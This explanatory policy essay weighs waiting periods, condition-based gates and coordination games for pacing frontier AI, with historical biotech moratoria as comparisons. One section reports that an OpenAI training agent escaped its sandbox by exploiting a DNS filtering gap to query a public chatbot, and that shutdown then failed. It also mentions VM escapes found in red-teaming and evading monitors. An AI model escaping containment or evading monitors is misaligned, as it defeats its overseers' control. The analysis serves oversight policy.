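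Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that the restriction ended on 30 June. In a statement on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, meaning the risk of their reaching people who should not have them. Without seeing the evaluation, an outsider can't tell whether the danger had fallen in 18 days or the department had become more willing to accept it.

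This hold shows that a government can stop a leading company's product within hours. It is weaker evidence that a gate would slow model succession. DW noted that the order applied to foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. American staff could therefore still use the models in research. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compares the capabilities of Anthropic's internal and public models from late February to late September. The internal models were ahead by about 5 points on average on a capability index, and the hold widened that gap to 5.4 points if the period when Fable was unavailable is counted.

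### OpenAI's September pause

By September OpenAI had stopped twice to improve its safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until smaller runs had given more evidence of alignment. The new rules included stronger isolation from the internet, designed so that a single breach would not let an agent out.

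On 20 September, 33 days after that announcement, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed the limits on its internet access. OpenAI had given it a research question and a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and used the gap to consult a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

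This time OpenAI said in advance what it would do before ending the pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as promising to wait until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the agent's model would not resume training; the company planned to start a new run with better alignment instead. Giving up a partly trained model is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI did not treat the pause as a formality.

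OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company strengthened containment and used its strongest models to attack the new defences. It reports on escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, among other subjects. This was a much harder test than the summer replay because the attackers were looking for gaps that nobody had yet found.

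If the reported 11 days are right, though, training restarted more than two weeks before outsiders could read this account, so nobody independent could have objected in time. OpenAI also decided how much red-teaming was enough. A search for unknown gaps has no clear stopping point, so a company under pressure can always stop after the next clean result.

The sequence is some evidence that condition-based holds end too early. In each case OpenAI fixed the weakness that had caused the trouble, and a few weeks later an agent found a different one. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI was still introducing the August measures when the September agent escaped, and its models kept improving. Still, a 60-day minimum would have extended the September pause by seven weeks, during which the red-teaming could have continued. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would have added three days.

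### Filing a fingerprint and waiting

The proposal by annawang is meant to leave as little as possible to negotiate. It applies to every checkpoint a company wants to use.

1. The company calculates a hash of a checkpoint's weights. A hash is a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, because changing even one weight produces a different string.
2. It sends the hash to an auditor, who records the date. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights, so filing creates no new opportunity to steal them.
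3. For the next X calendar days, the company may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may also go on training it, but this produces a new checkpoint with its own hash.
4. After X days, the company may use the checkpoint for other work, and the auditor can verify that its hash matches the one on file.

A rule like this needs a limited scope, or even minor updates to harmless models would have to wait. The rule covers a family of models once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a fixed level of capability are exempt. The company initially decides whether its model is covered, and pays a penalty if it turns out to be wrong.

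The narrow emergency exception lets the auditor release one named checkpoint early, and only to respond to a specific incident. The body that sets the standards must then confirm or revoke the decision within a fixed time. A company can't use the exception for a product launch or because a competitor has moved ahead.

The main strength of this design is that passing the gate doesn't require satisfying anyone. Lobbying an auditor who only records dates achieves little, and a reviewer can confirm that the count has reached 60 without understanding the model. Pressure would shift to the terms that still need judgement, such as "substantially more capable" and "safety testing". For example, a company might describe an experiment in automated research as a test of whether the model can do automated research safely.

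The hash also complicates repairs. Suppose testers find a fault on day 50 of a 60-day wait, and the company has a corrected version ready on day 55. The correction changes the weights, so the new version must wait until day 115, while the faulty one becomes available on day 60. A company in a hurry would be tempted to use the faulty version. Letting repairs keep the original date would remove the temptation, but someone would have to confirm that each one really was a repair, since companies would have a reason to label improvements as repairs. It might be better to let the auditor block the faulty version too, which would require only evidence of a known fault.

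### A date, a condition or both

A condition has an advantage over a date because it ties the length of the wait to the danger. OpenAI moved towards this kind of gate during its September pause. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that AI is harder to document rigorously than aviation or nuclear power.

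The escape on 20 September shows why. OpenAI already had a safety case for that run, based on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. People who understood a great deal apparently accepted it, and a reviewer who understood little probably would have too.

Some conditions are easy for anyone to check. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research, a rule that no official has to interpret. Brinton accepts that the rule wouldn't slow development enough by itself. It could also lead companies to test models less before release, since releasing a model would be the quickest way to start using it for research. Patel avoids part of this problem by also requiring 90 days of public use, which combines an easily checked condition with a date.

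A lag of the kind elifland and romeo discuss probably lasts longer than a freeze at a fixed capability level. Under the lag, better models become available every month without a new decision. Under the freeze, the gap between the models a company has and those it may use grows until somebody changes the level, so the pressure to change it grows too. However, a lag also lets through a dangerous model once it is old enough.

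A law can require a company both to wait a minimum time and to meet a condition before it starts. If a reviewer under pressure accepts weak evidence on day 5 of a 60-day wait, the company still cannot start until day 60. The minimum wait limits how much a lenient reviewer can shorten the delay, and the condition extends it for models that need longer.

### What happens when nobody answers

How pressure affects a gate depends on what happens to applications that go unanswered. Suppose an office can properly review four models a quarter and receives ten. If unanswered applications go ahead by default, six models are approved without review. A company that wants a quick approval then doesn't have to persuade anyone, because it gains just as much from a small budget for the regulator or a file too long to finish in time.

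If unanswered applications stay blocked, six of the ten models remain in the queue, and after a year there are 24. Companies will complain, probably with reason. The regulator can hire more staff, or it can give each file 40% of the usual attention and clear all ten. A default of "no" prevents models from being approved without a decision, but it increases the temptation to sign without reading. Drug review had this default throughout the period Carpenter studied, and approvals still bunched before the deadlines.

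Even when reviewers understand little, "no" is still the better default for a gate, because a named official remains answerable even for an unread file. Company fees could pay for enough reviewers to keep the queue short, as they do at the FDA, provided companies don't get a guaranteed decision date in return.

A default also has to work in practice. In August, OpenAI said staff should pause any activity its monitors had flagged as a likely breach of a critical boundary, unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. TechSpot reports that in the September escape, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. A legal default of "no" could fail in the same way if the company's systems kept running an unapproved model, so an auditor should occasionally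 test whether the systems stop when approval is missing.

| Design | A shorter wait | A thinner review | More exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar minimum | Prevents it unless the law changes | Does little, since days can pass without work | Does little unless the law limits exceptions |
| Condition published in advance | Does little, since a company can meet it early | Helps if an outsider checks the evidence | Makes an unjustified exception easier to spot |
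| Default of "no" | Prevents approval through delay | May make it worse when there is a backlog | May increase the demand for them |
| Narrow emergency clause | No effect | No effect | Limits them to specific incidents |

Of these designs, only a published condition that outsiders can check does much to prevent a superficial review. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of work, such as 20 business days of access for at least two outside groups, which would have the right to say publicly that the time was too short. Under that rule, Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 would have paused the review period until Apollo had what it needed.

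Exceptions need their own limits because each one can be reasonable on its own, but the chance of a mistake grows with their number. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI examined its paused workloads individually and let some resume under new controls. That is sensible engineering, but if each decision had a 3% chance of being a mistake, 20 independent decisions would have a 46% chance of including at least one. A law could make every exception expire after 30 days unless an official signed a renewal, and require the regulator to publish each exception with the name of the official who agreed to it.

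## Whether rivals stop at the same gate

A gate hurts a company much less if its competitors have to stop too. Supporters of gates hope that a known stopping point will help competitors slow down together, while opponents expect companies that don't stop to take the lead. The outcome depends largely on how much a competitor would gain by continuing while the others wait.

### Two developers and two games

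*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates payoffs for two rival countries, and the same numbers can describe two companies. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical company from the earlier example, has one competitor, Denholm. Each values survival at 1 and full control of the most advanced AI at 4, and they share control equally if both wait or both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a company's payoff and waiting subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both wait, 20% if one races and 40% if both race.

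If both companies wait, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If only one races, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both race, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

| Larkfield's payoff, then Denholm's | Denholm waits | Denholm races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield waits | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Larkfield races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had waited.

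Suppose instead that one company racing alone is as dangerous as two, with a 40% chance of catastrophe, and the other numbers stay the same. Racing alone is then worth only 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, and waiting while the other company races is worth 0.4.

| Larkfield's payoff, then Denholm's | Denholm waits | Denholm races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield waits | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| Larkfield races | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

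Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company prefers to wait if the other waits and to race if the other races. With these payoffs, Larkfield should wait if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that Denholm will.

Making the gate visible helps most in the assurance game, where seeing Denholm stop is enough to make Larkfield stop too. In the prisoner's dilemma, visibility alone makes matters slightly worse, because racing instead of waiting gains Larkfield 0.7 if Denholm is waiting but only 0.4 if Denholm is racing. The gate then needs a penalty as well. If the expected penalty for racing is more than 0.7, waiting is better for Larkfield whatever Denholm does. A regulator that caught half of all violations would therefore need a penalty of more than 1.4.

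The two games differ most when the law binds only one company. Suppose Larkfield is American and Denholm is not. In the prisoner's dilemma, Larkfield has to wait and gets 0.6 while Denholm races and gets 3.2, which is what opponents of gates fear. In the assurance game, Denholm sees that Larkfield must wait and does better by waiting as well. So the same national law could either put the foreign rival ahead or lead both companies to slow down, depending on how dangerous the rival thinks it would be to race alone.

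### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, treats safety as a matter of degree. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team would mind a rival's safe victory, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

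If the teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*

or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. At that level, the second team is just unwilling to cut enough corners to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity reduces it to 40%.

A gate in this model is a minimum level of safety. If both teams must keep *s* at 0.8 or above, the second team can't lower its safety enough to win, so the leader can be completely safe and still finish first. If the minimum applies only to the leader, the second team wins with a safety level just under 0.5. The chance of disaster still falls, from 70% to about 50%, because the second team gives up less safety to win. But a government would find it hard to justify to its voters a rule that made the leader lose.

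Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams generally take more risks the more they know about each other's skill. A regulator therefore has reason to publish whether each company has stopped, but not how close each one is to the next breakthrough.

### What companies said and did in 2026

In July, employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and senior scientists from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge, which players in an assurance game lack, means that everyone knows something and knows that the others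 know it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international.

Parrack (2026) notes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for pacing. Axios reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared a standard of safety.

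On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present limits and continued progress as parts of the same aim of keeping people in control. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

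| Step | What it obliges a company to do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| July open letter | Nothing | Nobody |
| September calls for pacing | Nothing | Nobody |
| OpenAI's September pause | Stop its own training and testing until it fixed a fault | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay | Hold back its own models and next run | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's proposed common limits | Nothing until companies agree on a limit | Nobody yet |

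None of these steps lets one company enforce another's commitment. The endorsements are also weak evidence of which game the companies are playing, because in both games every company prefers that all wait (2.5) rather than all race (1.0). Even a company in a prisoner's dilemma has a strong reason to ask for a rule that binds its competitors.

Companies' decisions to pause on their own are better evidence. OpenAI said its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic delayed its training run without a promise from anyone. In either game, a company should not stop while its rival races. These companies may have stopped because they considered their own models too dangerous to continue with, or because a few weeks' delay set them back much less than the payoffs in the tables suggest. Both explanations suggest that companies may accept short waits, but neither is evidence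 that they would hold back for a year.

### Perplexity as a common stopping point

Companies can't stop at the same place unless they can measure where they are. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), the model gives each actual token a probability *pᵢ*, and

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

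A lower figure means better prediction. At 0.69, the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as a coin toss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. He wants companies to commit to stopping at agreed limits until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI.

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their per-token scores hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two equally good models both score 1.4 per word, one that uses 1.4 tokens per word scores 1.0 per token, and one that uses two scores 0.7. Without an adjustment for this difference, the limit would stop Anthropic first. This is the easiest problem to fix, because an outside body could test every company's models on the same text and divide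 each model's total score by the number of characters.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity alone would be a poor limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the improvement. By his figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity), yet scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit could have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

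Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure. A company could alter its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan would also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise wants monitoring and AI's share of the work to get at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

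*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), by three members of the AI Futures Project, is more favourable. They agree that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They also think further training of existing models might be enough to produce superhuman AI researchers. They would still welcome the limit if a reasonable outside body judged compliance, because once companies had a common standard, they could improve it even if it was flawed.

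That seems right for a first agreement among companies that broadly want it to work, but it would be a weak basis for an agreement with a rival who wanted to cheat. Publishing detailed loss curves also tells competitors how far ahead or behind they are, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams took more risks when they had that kind of information.

### The American lead over China

No US law can make a Chinese company wait. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months, a figure Gan uses. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that China's best models lag by several months or more.

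Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, which would erase half of an eight-month US lead over China or all of a four-month one. But this assumes that slowing US companies wouldn't also slow Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues argue that it would, because Chinese companies would have less capable US models to distil (train on the outputs of) and worse algorithms to steal.

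Gan turns this argument into an equation. A follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by copying a share *δ* of the capability gap *G* each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months

Copying slows as the gap closes, because less remains to copy, so catching up takes longer than the size of the lead suggests. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about 12 months to catch up if America halted. If America's lead is six months, that estimate implies that copying accounts for about 80% of China's progress. Nobody has measured that share. If China copied nothing and kept pace through its own research, it would catch up in six months.

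A leader that only slows down is at less risk of being overtaken than one that stops. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the speed the leader could reach with the same capability. A leader that stays above that pace is never overtaken, although its lead shrinks. Even a gate that temporarily halved the speed of US research would leave that speed well above 13%.

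Under Amodei's proposal, however, Chinese developers could start to distil a new model as soon as it went on sale, and would lose only the later models that the wait delayed. Gan's simulations also suggest that the timing of the slowdown matters. If the follower keeps racing, a 21-month lag on the models used for research raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 87%, even though it makes the leader's own development safer. The lag slows the leader mainly late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. A 60-day wait would have a much smaller effect of the same kind.

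### Nine times the computing power

Avi Parrack, of the research group Forethought, thinks the real advantage of the United States over China is its computing power for AI, and that its lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. The United States has about nine times as much of this computing power as China, and a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, the US company's research is about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could match the Chinese company's pace with less than a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

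The American advantage in deployment is larger. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China to run AI workers, including defenders against cyberattacks. Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might not slow companies much, because escapes and failed training runs have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. It would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, a rival could take the lead overnight.

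Parrack lists three objections:

- China might pool its computing power while US companies keep theirs separate.
- Export controls on chips might fail while the United States is slowing down.
- The United States might lose its lead by accident, and China might pull ahead.

China could pool its computing power in a single project, which is a serious worry. If the US has nine times as much AI computing power as China, China has at most a tenth of the world's total. The AI Futures Project once estimated Google's share of advanced computing power at about 15% and OpenAI's at 5% to 10%. On those figures, the Chinese project could have as much as OpenAI and two-thirds as much as Google. US companies could pool theirs too, but competition law and their own rivalry would slow them down.

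Failed export controls would hurt the leader more than a gate would. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Anthropic has argued that closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If so, enforcing the controls would gain far more time than a 60-day gate would lose.

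An accidental loss of the lead might not be permanent. Gan simulates a leader that halts for 36 months while the follower advances in secret and overtakes it. The leader still finishes first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead. Even a temporary lead could do harm, though, because a country that was ahead for a year might use its AI for cyberattacks or weapons.

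### Why an agreement needs checking, and why it weakens

Gan finds that a pause of up to a year works almost as well without the follower as with it. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause reduces it to 27%. A joint pause can continue past the point when the follower would otherwise have overtaken the leader, and a 24-month joint pause reduces the chance to 7%. These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 94% if the leader pauses alone and 79% even with a 24-month joint pause.

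A longer pause therefore needs an agreement, and each side has the temptation in the first payoff table: 3.2 for racing in secret against 2.5 for complying. If the other side finds out in time and restarts, the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of discovery is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

That chance of discovery is lower than one might expect, but it covers only the period before the cheating country catches up. This period gets shorter as a pause goes on, because both countries keep buying chips and a secret programme that starts later can use more of them. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but there is less time to respond to a secret programme, and inspectors have to search harder to have the same chance of finding it.

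| Months into the pause | Time for a secret programme to catch up | Payoff from complying, after paying for inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

Neither country will pay for inspections once complying is worth less to it than the 1.0 it would get from an open race. In this example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research delays it to 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable.

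Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Deterrence still leaves a large risk, since a cheat who ignored the odds would succeed 68% of the time. The threat to restart also has to be believable. With the scenario's own, much higher risk from racing, a country that discovered cheating in the first six months would do better to keep waiting, and the other side would know it.

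The shrinking window hardly affects a 60-day gate, because the time to catch up falls by only about half a month over two months. The shrinkage matters for the long slowdown that Lifland wants, and for any gate whose reviewer keeps extending the wait.

Leading US companies are much closer to each other in AI capability than America is to China, so a secret advance by one would leave the others less time to respond. This makes a voluntary pact among them fragile. A law helps because a company can't refuse to pay for inspections and faces a penalty if it cheats. Inspectors would still need to account for all of a company's computing power, as Lifland argues for nearly every form of pacing. Rivals could trust each other's reports more easily if they all hosted embedded evaluators, as Anthropic plans to.

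### The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA

Biologists have twice stopped a promising line of research while they worked out how to make it safer. The first time was in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. One kind could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other used genes from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer.

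The request had no legal force, but scientists around the world appear to have respected it. They used the time to prepare an international meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where about 140 people discussed how to contain the risks. The participants ended the moratorium after seven months by agreeing on provisional rules. Researchers would match the precautions to the estimated danger, for example by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and would continue to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines for the research it funded. It began to relax them a few years later, as the feared accidents did not occur.

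The people at Asilomar understood little about the danger and relied mostly on informed guesses, but the pause was still useful because it had a purpose and a target date. It also resembled an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public money, and a scientist who broke the moratorium would have had to reveal it to publish.

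Competition made the later rules harder to keep. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco were racing other teams to clone the insulin gene and used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. By then the first biotechnology companies had started, and the NIH guidelines didn't bind privately funded research. AI developers in 2026 are much more like researchers in 1977 than in 1974, since they have investors waiting and can use their results without publishing them.

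### The pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. It also asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily. Experiments that made bird flu transmissible between ferrets had caused alarm in 2011, and earlier in 2014 federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox.

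Officials used the pause, which lasted more than three years, to commission a long study of risks and benefits, hold two public meetings at the National Academies, and get recommendations from a biosecurity advisory board. In December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services issued a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. The pause was a condition-based gate because it stayed in place until the new rules were ready.

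The pause also had gaps. It initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. It didn't bind private or foreign laboratories that took no US government money. The framework that followed led to only a handful of full reviews, and in 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the department for not explaining when a dangerous result counted as "reasonably anticipated". After three years of delay, the new rule still depended on an undefined phrase, much as Amodei's law would depend on "significantly greater capabilities".

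An earlier pause in the same field is the closest match to the waits that AI companies are discussing. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers from competing laboratories agreed to a public 60-day pause in work on making bird flu more transmissible. They extended it until January 2013, while governments reviewed their safety rules. The comparison is imperfect because the group was small, its members knew one another, and none of them had a product to sell.
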